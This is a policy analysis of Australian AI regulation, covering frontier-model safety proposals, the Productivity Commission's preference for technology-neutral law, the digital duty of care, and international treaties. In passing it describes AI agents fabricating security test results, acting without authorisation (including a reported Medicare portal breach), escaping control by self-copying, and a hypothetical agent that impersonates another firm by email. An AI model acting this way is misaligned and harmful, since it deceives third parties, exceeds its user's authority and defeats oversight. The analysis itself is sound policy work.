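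Groups on the other side also want protection from AI in ordinary use. Electronic Frontiers Australia warned that the National AI Plan put adoption ahead of citizens' safety and digital rights. The March 2025 letter also called for guardrails on high-risk AI generally. Good Ancestors is between the two sides. It supports meaningful duties on frontier developers, but warned in 2024 that a single set of guardrails for every system, developer and deployer would regulate some too much, others too little, or both.

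Jay is right that many current errors will become rarer. But better AI won't fix a harmful decision that an organisation intended, and people may trust a mostly reliable agent with work where its remaining errors are serious. These are reasons to regulate how AI is used, but those rules needn't be the same as the rules for companies training frontier models, or even be in the same Act.

Jay was still dissatisfied in 2026. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay welcomed the AISI but complained that the government had ignored the two most important categories of risk, one of which was misuse of highly capable models.

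### The comparison with aviation

Campaigners often compare AI with flying. In the March 2025 letter, they argued that Australians hesitate to use AI because Australia hasn't built the systems that would give them confidence in it. Noetel contrasted a survey of 933 Australians, in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, with expert assessments that put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher. Noetel likened that risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

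Noetel puts deaths in commercial aviation at about 150 a year, and four thousand times that is 600,000 a year, or roughly 45 million by 2100. AI is not killing people at anything like that rate, so the figure appears to spread a small chance of an enormous disaster evenly over the rest of the century. Noetel cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. At 2%, the catastrophe would have to kill more than two billion people on average to give 45 million expected deaths. Averages like this are a legitimate way to compare risks, but the image of daily crashes hides the fact that the AI figure comes from people's estimates, not from a count like the aviation crash rate.

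Aviation is most useful as a model for the law's rules on incident reporting. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau requires notification of accidents and serious incidents affecting aircraft, and Good Ancestors wants a similar requirement for AI failures and near-misses. People could learn from near-misses without first agreeing on how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

The comparison with aviation works less well for certification. An aircraft inspector has a specification to check against, while Good Ancestors concedes that AI models have no standard set of evaluations, pass marks or certification claims. It proposes starting with disclosure, where the developer states what its model can do and what risks it carries, and the AISI or another evaluator checks the statement. Parliament could also let a regulator adopt international standards as they appear, as Australia does in many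 technical fields. This approach seems sensible, but it falls far short of the safety standards applied to airlines.

The comparison with aviation is weakest when harm crosses borders. Australia can protect passengers by grounding an unsafe aircraft, but if somebody overseas uses a model to start a pandemic, banning that model in Australia won't keep the disease out. Jay made the same point about a system that escapes control, and concluded that the rules must eventually be international.

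### The AI Legislation Stress Test

Good Ancestors published its main piece of evidence, the AI Legislation Stress Test, in August 2025. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had recommended a pause on mandatory guardrails until the government worked out which risks existing regulators could not handle, and the Stress Test attempted that analysis.

It drew on 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. The press release says they were from "top universities, law firms and AI labs", but neither the release nor the *Horizon 2* submission explains how Good Ancestors recruited them or how many others it approached. The three contributors quoted in the release were a leader of AI safety work at Arcadia Impact, an AI governance researcher at MIT FutureTech and a philosopher at the ANU, so at least some of the panel already worked on AI risk.

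The experts considered five threats:

- **Unreliable agent actions:** an agent pursues the right goal badly, for example by inventing the results of a security test.
- **Unauthorised agent actions:** an agent competently does something its user didn't ask for, such as breaking into a database while doing market research.
- **Open-weight misuse:** somebody removes the safeguards from a published model.
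- **Access to dangerous capabilities:** a model helps people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.
- **Loss of control:** a lab can no longer control a model, perhaps because it copies or improves itself.

For each threat, they judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be. The method came from Britain's National Risk Assessment. "Moderate" harm began at about nine deaths or A$20 million in economic cost, "significant" at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and "catastrophic" at more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

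| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate harm likely (55% chance or more) | Harm could be significant or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The threats the panel considered most likely were mostly not the ones it considered worst. Only 18% thought loss of control was likely to cause moderate harm within five years, but 54% thought it would be catastrophic if it happened. The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top priority for policy. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) puts the chance of that threat at 40–50% over five years, with 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in damage a year if it happened.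 It puts loss of control at 10–20%, and rates it as comparable with pandemics in Britain's official assessment.

Some of these results are less dramatic than they look. A$20 million is a small loss for a national economy, and one misbehaving agent in a large company might cause it. "Catastrophic" harm is also far short of extinction. According to the submission, the experts estimated how bad the harm could be if it occurred, not what regulation would prevent. The press release nonetheless says that 42% of them expected catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities "unless Government puts effective regulation in place".

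With 64 people on the panel, the gap between 86% for open-weight misuse and 84% for dangerous capabilities is about one person. How the panel was selected matters more than its size. If Good Ancestors found its experts mainly through people who already worried about AI, a large majority for "inadequate" was likely from the start, and the 86% can't be generalised to all Australian experts.

A panel like this is still useful for finding gaps, because readers can check the gaps without trusting the percentages. In August 2025 Australia had no binding rules for general-purpose models as such. Even if the panel exaggerated the danger, no regulator was responsible for it. The unauthorised-agent scenario was also a good guess, since an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal within a year. But the panel was asked whether Australia's existing measures were adequate, and an answer of "inadequate"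 doesn't show that an AI Act would do better.

A larger survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found similar concern about severe outcomes. It polled 272 international experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. This makes it harder to dismiss the Stress Test as the opinion of one campaign's supporters, though neither survey shows whether the experts' probabilities are accurate.

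### What Australians tell pollsters

Campaigners also argue that the public wants AI regulated and will use it more once it is. Noetel's survey of 933 people has the most detailed questions. When respondents had to choose, 74% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Similarly, 72% wanted the government to prioritise managing risks over driving innovation. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI was safe.

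Noetel also asked about trade-offs, which is more informative than simply asking whether people want safety. Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half refused to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for an end to climate change and 20 more years of life. That share is striking, but it also suggests that the public is roughly split when the benefits are large enough.

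A study for the Minderoo Foundation surveyed more than 2,000 people. According to the Harden Murrumburrah Express, 68% said they would be more likely to trust AI with clear laws in place, and 59% wanted AI to be subject to rules even if they limited its benefits. Both Noetel and Minderoo favour stronger safeguards, so the wording of their questions deserves scrutiny. But the majorities are large, and most people still supported rules when questions mentioned a drawback.

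Campaigners have used some other figures loosely. After a University of Melbourne and KPMG study in 2025, Australians for AI Safety announced that 78% of Australians "demand stronger government regulation". Good Ancestors later cited the same study as finding that 78% were concerned about negative outcomes. Both claims could be true, but being concerned about negative outcomes is different from wanting regulation.

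The claim that regulation would increase adoption is less well supported. In Noetel's survey, nine in ten people said safeguards such as testing and audits would increase their trust. But the main barrier to using AI was privacy, at 57%, which testing models for bioweapons knowledge would not address. In the Melbourne study, half of Australians used AI regularly although only 36% were willing to trust it, so some people evidently use AI despite distrusting it.

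People who want AI regulated don't necessarily want frontier models regulated. Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report* (2025) found that concern centred on children and young people, and that most participants didn't understand well how AI works. A politician guided only by polls might reasonably start by regulating chatbots for teenagers.

### Supporters in parliament

Before the 2025 election, Australians for AI Safety asked parties and candidates whether they supported an institute and an AI Act with guardrails and clear liability for developers and deployers. According to the group's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*, four parties fully backed both: the Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots, a right-wing populist party. Neither Labor nor the Coalition was among them. The Libertarian Party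 generally opposed the policies as "government schemes".

Several independents on the crossbench (members outside both the government and the main opposition) also endorsed both policies. One was Senator David Pocock, who had sat on the Senate committee and recommended an institute in 2024. After hearing what Britain and Canada spent on theirs, he had said, "That seems very doable to me". By August 2025, Labor was divided. Ayres preferred a "lighter touch", while Husic, no longer a minister, called for a comprehensive framework.

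In *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025), Kate Chaney, the independent member for Curtin in Western Australia, proposed an independent body that would test AI systems before and after release, for example to see whether a new OpenAI model could help create chemical weapons. It would also watch for harm from existing tools, such as chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts. Chaney called it a "no-regret" first step and did not want it to have regulatory powers. It would get early access to models by working closely with developers, so a developer could presumably refuse.

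Chaney also wants legislation. *Making Technology Safe* argues for a "holistic approach" covering transparency, safety and responsibility, and calls it an urgent priority for this parliament. The bills Chaney has introduced are narrower. One would criminalise downloading AI tools built to produce child sexual abuse material. Another, summarised in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), would set safeguards for automated decisions by federal agencies. Neither would require a frontier developer to test a model.

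Chaney has had more success amending a government bill. In October 2026 the government accepted Chaney's amendments to the digital duty of care bill, including one on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and foster a child's dependence on them. The House passed the bill on 28 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. It was unclear whether the Senate would pass the bill, because the Coalition had said it would not vote for it.

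## The case for regulating uses of AI instead of frontier models

The digital duty of care that Chaney amended regulates what online services do to their users, not how companies train models. Two groups think most AI law should take this approach, though they agree on little else. In 2025 and early 2026, the government, the Productivity Commission and business groups argued that existing laws already cover most of the harm AI can do. Some legal and social researchers think those laws are failing and want new ones, mainly for harm people already suffer, such as unfair automated decisions and deepfakes.

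### Why the government relied on existing law

*Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the Australian Government's National AI Plan, starts from the view that Australian law is "largely technology-neutral". A ban on misleading customers applies whether a salesperson or a chatbot misleads them. The government therefore left each regulator in charge of AI in its own field. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), for example, deals with AI in medical devices, and the eSafety Commissioner deals with AI-generated abuse online. Parliament would add a targeted law where a specific harm needed one. The government also noted that businesses were often unsure who would be liable if AI went wrong, and thought that explaining how current law applied would help them adopt AI.

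The government's approach still covered frontier models. It distinguished "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and training, from "downstream" harms, which people experience when somebody uses the model. The AISI would study both. If more regulation proved necessary, the government would "not hesitate to intervene". Until then, the AISI would examine models without having any powers over developers. Those powers belonged to other bodies, which did not examine models.

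The Australian Government (2026) kept to this approach in its reply to the Senate committee, tabled on 1 April. It listed the economy-wide laws that apply to AI, including privacy, consumer, workplace safety, corporations and anti-discrimination law. It also said the AISI, with A$29.8 million over four years, "will not be a regulator". The committee had recommended a dedicated Act, but the government restated its preference for existing law without explaining why such an Act would be worse.

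### The Productivity Commission's order of work

The Productivity Commission made the argument in much more detail. Its interim report of August 2025 called for AI-specific rules only as "a last resort", according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. The final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), came out in December, just after the National AI Plan, and welcomed the plan's approach.

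The Commission wants agencies to start with a use of AI and ask how much harm it adds, then ask who could prevent that harm and whether an existing law already covers it, perhaps with better enforcement. If not, the government should amend that law or write a new one that doesn't mention any technology. It should consider a law about AI only if that fails.

The preference for technology-neutral law is practical. A general law against discriminating against job applicants applies whether or not the employer uses AI, while a law that covered only discrimination with AI would miss employers who discriminate without it and discourage firms from using software that might be fairer. The Commission's preferred example is the 2024 law on sexual deepfakes, which made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images were real or fake.

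The Commission describes four kinds of gap that agencies might find:

- **A new harm, or a rare one that AI makes common.** Deepfakes are the example. The remedy is a technology-neutral law.
- **A law that covers the harm but may not cover AI.** Parliament can fix the definitions.
- **A law that clearly applies, but AI makes breaches much more common.** Fraud is an example. Regulators may need more money, or courts higher penalties.
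- **A law that depends on finding someone liable, which AI makes difficult.** The Commission thinks the remedy will vary from law to law.

Some of this work has been useful. The TGA reviewed its own Act and found it "largely appropriate" for AI, but thought that terms such as "manufacturer" might need amending. A general AI Act could easily have duplicated the TGA's rules on medical software without anyone noticing that those terms might need to change.

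The Commission had three objections to the mandatory guardrails proposed in 2024. It thought they ignored existing regulation, could treat every general-purpose model above some technical threshold as high-risk, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and regulated processes such as testing instead of outcomes. The first objection is overstated, because under the department's option for a standalone Act, a sector's own law would have taken precedence where it gave similar protection. It also has little force against a law that applies only to frontier developers, because no sector law already covers model training. The second objection is to a feature that supporters of a frontier law want.

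The third argument is more serious, since a duty to test does not by itself stop a dangerous release. For most products, it is better to penalise bad outcomes and let companies work out how to avoid them, but a penalty imposed after an engineered pandemic would do very little good.

The Commission also argued that Australia should be a "regulation taker", following overseas rules so that companies don't have to meet a separate Australian set, but it found no consensus to follow. In December 2025, countries and American states with 35% of the economic output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had broad AI laws, those with another 16% had narrow ones, and those with the remaining 49% had none. One of the narrow laws was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, so Australia could have followed overseas rules by copying a frontier law from the state where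 several of the main developers are based.

### What the $116 billion measures

The Commission's best-known estimate is that AI could raise Australia's annual gross domestic product (GDP) by about A$116 billion over a decade. This is the gain in a single year once the full effect has arrived, assuming current population and employment, not a ten-year total.

The calculation starts with multifactor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The Commission took the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate for the United States and changed two of its assumptions.

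| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those where using it would pay | 23% | 70% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in the affected part | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain for the whole economy over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The Commission raised the figure in the second row because computing costs are falling quickly and most firms can rent a ready-made system instead of building their own. It raised the figure in the fourth row because AI often saves equipment and office space as well as labour, which it assumed happens in half of uses. Dividing 2.3% by labour's share of income, 53%, gives a gain in labour productivity of about 4.3%. That is roughly A$116 billion on a GDP of A$2.67 trillion.

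These are reasonable guesses, and the Commission is open about the uncertainty. The estimates it reviewed range from 0.5% to 13%, and the lowest would be worth about A$26 billion. UTS's *Australia can adopt a third way on artificial intelligence* (2025) pointed out that Acemoglu was much less optimistic. But the Commission notes that most of the evidence on time savings comes from older models, so its figure could well be too low.

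The bigger problem is that people treat the figure as a measure of what regulation would cost, when it is an estimate of what AI is worth. The Commission says it could not estimate the effect of AI reforms directly. The calculation therefore doesn't help to determine whether a frontier law would cost Australia 1% of the benefit, which is a little over A$1 billion a year, or 20%, which would be a disaster by most standards.

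### Would early rules deter investment?

The Commission drew its evidence on cost from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. After it took effect, European firms cut their data storage by 26% relative to American ones, and investment in technology start-ups fell by 24%. Another study found that the number of new apps entering the global market halved. The Commission acknowledged that most of these results are short-term and that firms may have adapted since.

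The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data. Comparing the 2024 guardrails to it is fair enough, because they would have covered deployers across the economy. A law for frontier developers would apply directly to perhaps a dozen companies, all used to spending large sums on testing. It could still affect Australian businesses if a developer held back a new model to avoid the paperwork, as Jay says Anthropic did with Claude in Europe.

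Business groups told the Commission that the prospect of regulation was already doing damage. The Australian Information Industry Association said a "wait-and-see" effect was dampening investment. Westpac argued that banks were already subject to extensive rules, many of which apply when they use AI. Amazon, the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council and National Australia Bank wanted mandatory rules delayed until the reviews of existing law were complete.

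These companies have an interest in lighter rules, but other firms wanted the government to decide. MYOB, which makes accounting software, said it would "value clarity" on whether the guardrails would go ahead and who in the supply chain would carry the risk. The health company Montu worried about overreach, but also said that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". Waiting for more reviews doesn't give either company that clarity. A short, definite law might create less uncertainty than a long wait to find out whether there will be one.

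The government's later actions provide some evidence of this. Albanese promised mandatory standards about seven months after the National AI Plan, which an investor might have trusted to settle the matter.

### Researchers who want more law, aimed at present harm

In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, Bello y Villarino, of the University of Sydney, and Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology, argue that the National AI Plan leaves courts, agencies and businesses to work out on their own how old laws apply (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026). Both are members of the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national research centre. Like the Commission, they care about predictability, but they draw the opposite conclusion from it. AI systems are complex, partly autonomous and often hard to explain, which makes it hard to hold anyone liable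 for what they do. Australian courts have had almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. The rules for government's own use of AI are also scattered across at least 21 state and federal policies.

The two authors say they identified these limits in 2023, and the government's own consultation reached much the same conclusion in January 2024. They therefore have some reason to be impatient with the Commission, which wants to look for gaps before anyone legislates. ADM+S told the Commission that an overarching AI law was needed to make existing laws work, because the opacity of AI systems made them "extremely difficult" to apply. The Commission replied that this was true of some laws but not others, and that only a review could show which.

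The Human Technology Institute, a research group at the University of Technology Sydney, suggested a quick review of existing law alongside work on the guardrails. The institute (2025) called for a "proactive regulatory response" that dealt with harms and spread the gains from AI. *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report* also objected to Australia being merely a regulation taker. The Commission rejected the parallel approach because lawmakers would be designing the guardrails without knowing what the reviews had found. That objection is fair for a law covering the whole economy, though it would have been easier to answer if the government had set a deadline for the reviews.

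In July 2026, a week after Albanese's speech, six ministers issued a list of safety priorities, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. They promised:

- a digital duty of care
- a second round of privacy reform
- work on AI safety in the workplace
- a look at consumer law on surveillance pricing, where a shop uses personal data to set prices, and on agents that buy and sell
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies

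*Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* (Fraser, 2026) described most of these priorities as old policies that the government had let drift. The Robodebt royal commission had recommended rules on automated decisions in July 2023. The Treasury had reported in October 2025 that consumer law was largely fit for AI, so Fraser found it odd that consumer risks were among the new priorities nine months later. The government had also spent 15 months and A$200,000 setting up an expert advisory body on AI before scrapping it. Fraser wanted someone to be in charge of making these policies work together.

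Fraser does not oppose frontier rules, and the same article calls for a better-funded and more independent AISI with power to hold AI providers to account, which is close to what Good Ancestors wants. The two differ mostly in their priorities. Fraser starts with fairness, accountability and transparency in all high-impact uses, and treats testing of advanced models as one part of the job.

In *Australia wants to 'manage' AI*, Matulionyte (2026), a law professor at Macquarie University, was more forgiving. Matulionyte said avoiding hard regulation was in line with international trends, since in July the EU was weakening and delaying parts of its AI Act and Japan had opted for voluntary guidance. But Matulionyte thought much more work was needed on misinformation, deepfakes and unsafe health apps.

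### The digital duty of care

Fraser saw one "possible bright spot" in the duty of care, because it could be general and flexible. The legislation has moved faster than Fraser feared. Parliament passed it on 25 November 2026 after the government made a deal with the Greens, according to *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026). The Act requires online services to take measures to keep users safe, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists AI chatbot providers among the services covered.

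People who suffer harm will also be able to sue. According to Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026), which relies partly on another outlet's reading of the bill, a claimant must show that the provider breached its duty and that the breach substantially contributed to the harm. One bad conversation does not by itself prove a breach. Courts can award damages, including for emotional distress. The duty and the right to sue start 12 months after the bill receives Royal Assent, so neither will apply before late 2027.

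This law targets harm rather than how AI works, as the Commission prefers, but it is also binding and gives people a remedy of their own, as the researchers wanted. It will probably do more than any law on frontier models for a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm. It does much less about a model that harms someone other than its user.

### An example: an agent costs a stranger money

Suppose a wholesaler in Geelong rents an AI agent that runs on an American developer's general-purpose model. The wholesaler tells it to get a delayed shipment onto tonight's flight, which is full. Without being told to lie, the agent emails the freight company, pretends to write for a seafood exporter, and gives up the exporter's space. The freight clerk believes the email, so the exporter has to sell its lobsters locally and loses A$60,000.

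The exporter has no contract with the wholesaler or the developer, so its best option is the Australian Consumer Law, which is part of the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. Some of that law protects businesses as well as consumers.

| Law | Claim against the wholesaler | Claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading conduct (section 18 of the Consumer Law) | Good, if the court treats the agent's email as the wholesaler's conduct | Weak, because the developer sent no email |
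| Consumer guarantees | None, because the exporter bought nothing | None, for the same reason |
| Liability for defective goods | None, because the wholesaler made nothing | Very weak, because this covers injury and some property damage but not lost business |
| Negligence | Possible, if letting the agent send emails unchecked was careless | Difficult, because the exporter must prove careless design or testing |

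Section 18 suits the exporter well because it doesn't require any intention to mislead, and a business can claim even if the false statement was made to somebody else, provided the statement caused its loss. If the wholesaler argued that the agent was responsible for the email, a court would probably treat the agent as a tool the wholesaler chose to use, because software is not a legal person. This isn't certain, since the Commission lists whether an AI model could be somebody's "agent" in law as a question that needs examining.

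So the Commission's general point survives. An old law that doesn't mention AI gives the exporter somebody to sue.

The developer, however, could avoid liability in several ways. It made no statement that the exporter could sue over, unless the exporter can trace the loss to a misleading claim about how safe the model was. In negligence, courts are reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's purely financial loss. Even if a court recognised a duty of care, the exporter would have to prove that better training or testing would have prevented this email, using evidence that the developer holds. No current law requires the developer to have run a particular test or published the result.

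The wholesaler could try to recover its money from the developer. But for services that businesses typically buy, the Consumer Law lets a supplier limit its liability for a breached guarantee to providing the service again or paying the cost of doing so. The wholesaler might therefore receive only a month's free subscription, which would cover little of the A$60,000.

Blaming the developer could even leave the exporter worse off. In claims like this, Australian law generally makes each wrongdoer pay only for its own share of the loss. If a court found the developer 60% responsible and the exporter could not collect from it, the exporter could recover only A$24,000, from the wholesaler.

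The developer would be more exposed if the agent had physically injured someone. A manufacturer can be liable for injuries from unsafe goods without any proof of carelessness, and "goods" includes software. The parties would still argue about whether an online model is a good or a service, and about who manufactured it. According to the Productivity Commission, the Treasury's review found that the definition of "manufacturer" may need amending to clarify duties along the AI supply chain. There is also a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could help a company whose models behave in ways that even the people who train them don't expect.

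Parliament could close most of these gaps without a frontier law. For example, it could make developers and deployers jointly liable for what agents do, which would give developers a reason to test for lying. This would be a sensible reform, and the ministers' promise to look at agents in consumer law may lead to something like it.

### What sector regulators never see

Supporters of a frontier law reply that sector regulation comes too late and applies to the wrong company. No sector regulator examines a general-purpose model before its release. If a medical device contains one, the TGA reviews the device, and perhaps some tests of the model for that purpose, but it isn't responsible for checking whether the model can also design a toxin.

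The Commission's method makes it hard to find legal gaps for dangers that don't arise from a particular use of AI. The Commission asks each agency to begin with a use in its own field, and even its last resort, a law about AI, is "only for use cases of AI". Yet some of the dangers that worry frontier campaigners could arise before a model has any customers, such as a developer losing control of it on the developer's own computers. The Commission cites the International AI Safety Report and lists loss of control and biological attacks as possible harms, but none of its examples of legal gaps deals with either.

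In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay made a similar complaint about the government's April reply, arguing that a reply to a report on adopting nuclear energy would rightly discuss physical safety. Jay was glad that Anthropic was being careful about who got its most capable models, but said governments everywhere had failed by letting people's security depend on companies' voluntary good behaviour.

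Car safety, which the Commission's own report discusses, is a better analogy than aviation. Besides road rules and lawsuits, Australia deals with dangerous cars by requiring each model to meet the Australian Design Rules before anyone can import it. The Commission says the government did this because it judged that technology-neutral rules would not be enough for design defects. The same reasoning would justify checks on AI models if their defects are serious enough and testers can find them. Both conditions are open to dispute, but settling them requires evidence rather than a general preference for technology-neutral law.

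Supporters of regulating only uses have a reasonable answer on misuse. Using AI to attack a hospital is already a serious crime, and the police can pursue the attacker whichever model was used. That is enough for ordinary offences, but not if the attacker is anonymous or overseas, or if one successful attack would be catastrophic. The case for regulating only uses is therefore strongest where harm is limited and someone can pay for it afterwards, which includes most uses of AI in Australia today.

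### Positions since July 2026

The government no longer treats regulating uses and regulating frontier models as a choice between the two. In a July speech Charlton divided AI safety into two "horizons", the first for everyday matters such as children's apps and automated welfare decisions, and the second for frontier risks. Lawyers disagreed about how far the policy had moved. Matulionyte understood Albanese's standards as a softer alternative to hard regulation. The law firm White & Case told clients in its *Australian AI Update* that the government had concluded that AI "requires purpose-built regulation". The November announcement of binding duties for frontier companies suggests that White & Case's interpretation was more accurate.

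The government said the November duties were meant to build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes. It has offered no more evidence for that than business groups offered for the opposite view, and under the same prime minister it had recently said that existing laws gave business certainty.

The Commission's recommendation of December 2025 still stands, and the November duties don't follow it. The government did not wait for a full set of reviews, and the duties apply to a kind of company rather than to a use of AI. The industry submissions are less useful as a guide to the new proposal because they were mostly about guardrails that would have bound banks, retailers and software firms. A company like Westpac might prefer a law that puts more of the burden on the developers it buys from.

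Legal academics have commented more on the duty of care. Tina Popa of RMIT University welcomed the right to sue because regulators' fines "may not always be enough" to change the behaviour of the largest companies. Aashish Srivastava of Monash University thought it could strengthen accountability, according to So. But Google warned that the online safety bill could cut under-18s off from Gmail, according to a headline alongside iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

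## Whether to legislate before an international treaty

The business groups that asked for delay wanted Australia to finish reviewing its existing laws first. Another argument for delay is that frontier AI is an international problem, so governments should agree on rules together before Australia writes a law to match. This argument would apply even if the reviews found large gaps in existing laws.

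### The case for waiting

A model trained in California can harm people in Perth whether or not anyone in Australia has tested it. Albanese made this point at the United Nations in September 2026, when he listed dangers including biological weapons and loss of control and said the risks would "increasingly cross borders" (AAP News, *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*). His prepared remarks for a summit that week included the line "Global challenges cannot be solved by countries acting alone" (The Queenslander, *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion*, 2026).

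An Australian law could not remove a danger of this kind, because banning a model in Australia would not keep out a virus that someone designed with it overseas. Australia would bear the full burden of its law, while other countries would get most of any safety it created. Every other country has the same reason to wait for someone else to act first, which is the usual argument for a treaty.

Differing national rules also cost money. If twenty countries each require their own tests in their own format, a developer's safety staff could spend much of the year on paperwork. Australia produces less than 2% of the world's output, so a company might well leave the country until last. It might also put its next data centre somewhere that requires less, and Australia would then lose the investment without becoming any safer.

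In Australia, the Productivity Commission comes closest to arguing that the country should wait for a treaty. It wants Australia to be a "regulation taker" because of the cost of separate national rules, though it would follow any overseas rules that became common and did not insist on a treaty. Albanese accepts most of the premises of the argument for waiting but still plans to legislate early in 2027. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he has called for the US and China to agree on a pact similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026) quotes an interview in which he called them "the big two giants".

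The case for waiting for a treaty is strong for a rule meant to prevent a pandemic but weak for one that requires companies to tell the Australian government what has happened in Australia. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reports that OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August and notified the government on 10 September. A duty to notify within days would have helped Australia even if no other country had one.

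The worry about investment also applies to some rules more than others. The November duties would cover frontier companies operating in Australia, so a company that built its data centre in Malaysia would still have to comply unless it stopped selling to Australians. The September consultation's conditions on frontier training would be easier to avoid, because a company could train its models in another country.

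### The view that only a limit on development would do

Other people want a treaty because they think national testing rules are inadequate, whatever they cost. They argue that if nobody can control an AI system much more capable than people, testing it and publishing the results won't help much. In their view, the only adequate rule would stop companies from building such a system until they can control it, and it would have to apply everywhere at once.

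The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, took this view in an open letter in October 2025. The letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and has public support, The Jakarta Post (2025) reported. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* makes a similar demand of the British government. A September 2025 letter, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, was less sweeping. According to Semafor, it said an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" was necessary and should build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments.

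The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 commentary from the Sydney foreign policy think tank, argues that competition makes it difficult for any one company or country to slow down alone, so a slowdown has to be collective, under an international agreement. Such an agreement could, for example, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a new model.

Compliance with the cap would be difficult to check. A government that can't tell whether its rivals are obeying the cap has a reason to assume the worst and break it too. Early research suggests that inspectors might detect training from a data centre's pattern of electricity use. The commentary proposes that Australia fund more of this research, and argues that having no frontier developers is an advantage because Australian inspectors would have no local company to favour and no rival program that could use what they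 learned. However, China is unlikely to regard Australia as neutral, because Australia is an American ally. In November, Australia also joined a US-led declaration on AI supply chains, which China currently dominates, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026).

People who want a limit on AI development can object that a national testing law would give false comfort. Once there is a regulator and a set of fines, a minister can tell voters that the government has dealt with frontier AI, and developers can advertise that they comply. The public may then lose interest in a treaty, even though the most dangerous model might be one that a company uses internally and never offers to Australians.

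This could happen, but so could the opposite. Disclosure gives people specific things to worry about. Pearlman describes how the Australian government used one of these, the Medicare breach, to strengthen its case for joining an international call for controls. A cap on training would also require governments to know who is training what, and a transparency duty is one way to find out. So supporters of a cap have good reason to want disclosure laws now, as long as nobody presents those laws as enough.

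### The reply to both arguments

Supporters of a national law mostly agree that the rules should eventually be international. Jay said so in 2024 while asking for an Australian licensing scheme. Supporters disagree about whether to legislate before a treaty. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Pearlman that companies wanting to operate in Australia should have to follow its rules and report regularly on their evaluations. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the UN that countries should act on AI immediately and not repeat their mistakes with social networks.

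Treaties are slow, which is the most obvious reason not to wait for one. The Lowy Institute commentary cites the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as an Australian success. In 1996 a single country could block the text because the negotiators were working by consensus, so Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly. But thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it and several, including the US and China, have not. Nearly all countries have still stopped nuclear testing through national moratoriums, while an international network of stations, 21 of them in Australia, monitors for explosions. In this case, national restraint achieved much of the treaty's aim without the treaty being in force.

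Governments can negotiate faster than that. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, began work on an AI convention in 2022 and opened it for signature in September 2024. Australia took part as an observer. But the convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't require anyone to test a frontier model before release. It also gives each country considerable choice in how to apply it to private companies.

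Parliament would have to legislate even if there were an AI treaty, because signing a treaty does not change anyone's duties under Australian law. The government usually gets the necessary Act passed before it ratifies. Parliament passed the Ozone Protection Act 1989 a few months before Australia ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and the Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Act 1998 just before Australia ratified the landmine treaty. If Australia waited for an AI treaty, it would not start drafting its bill until the negotiations ended.

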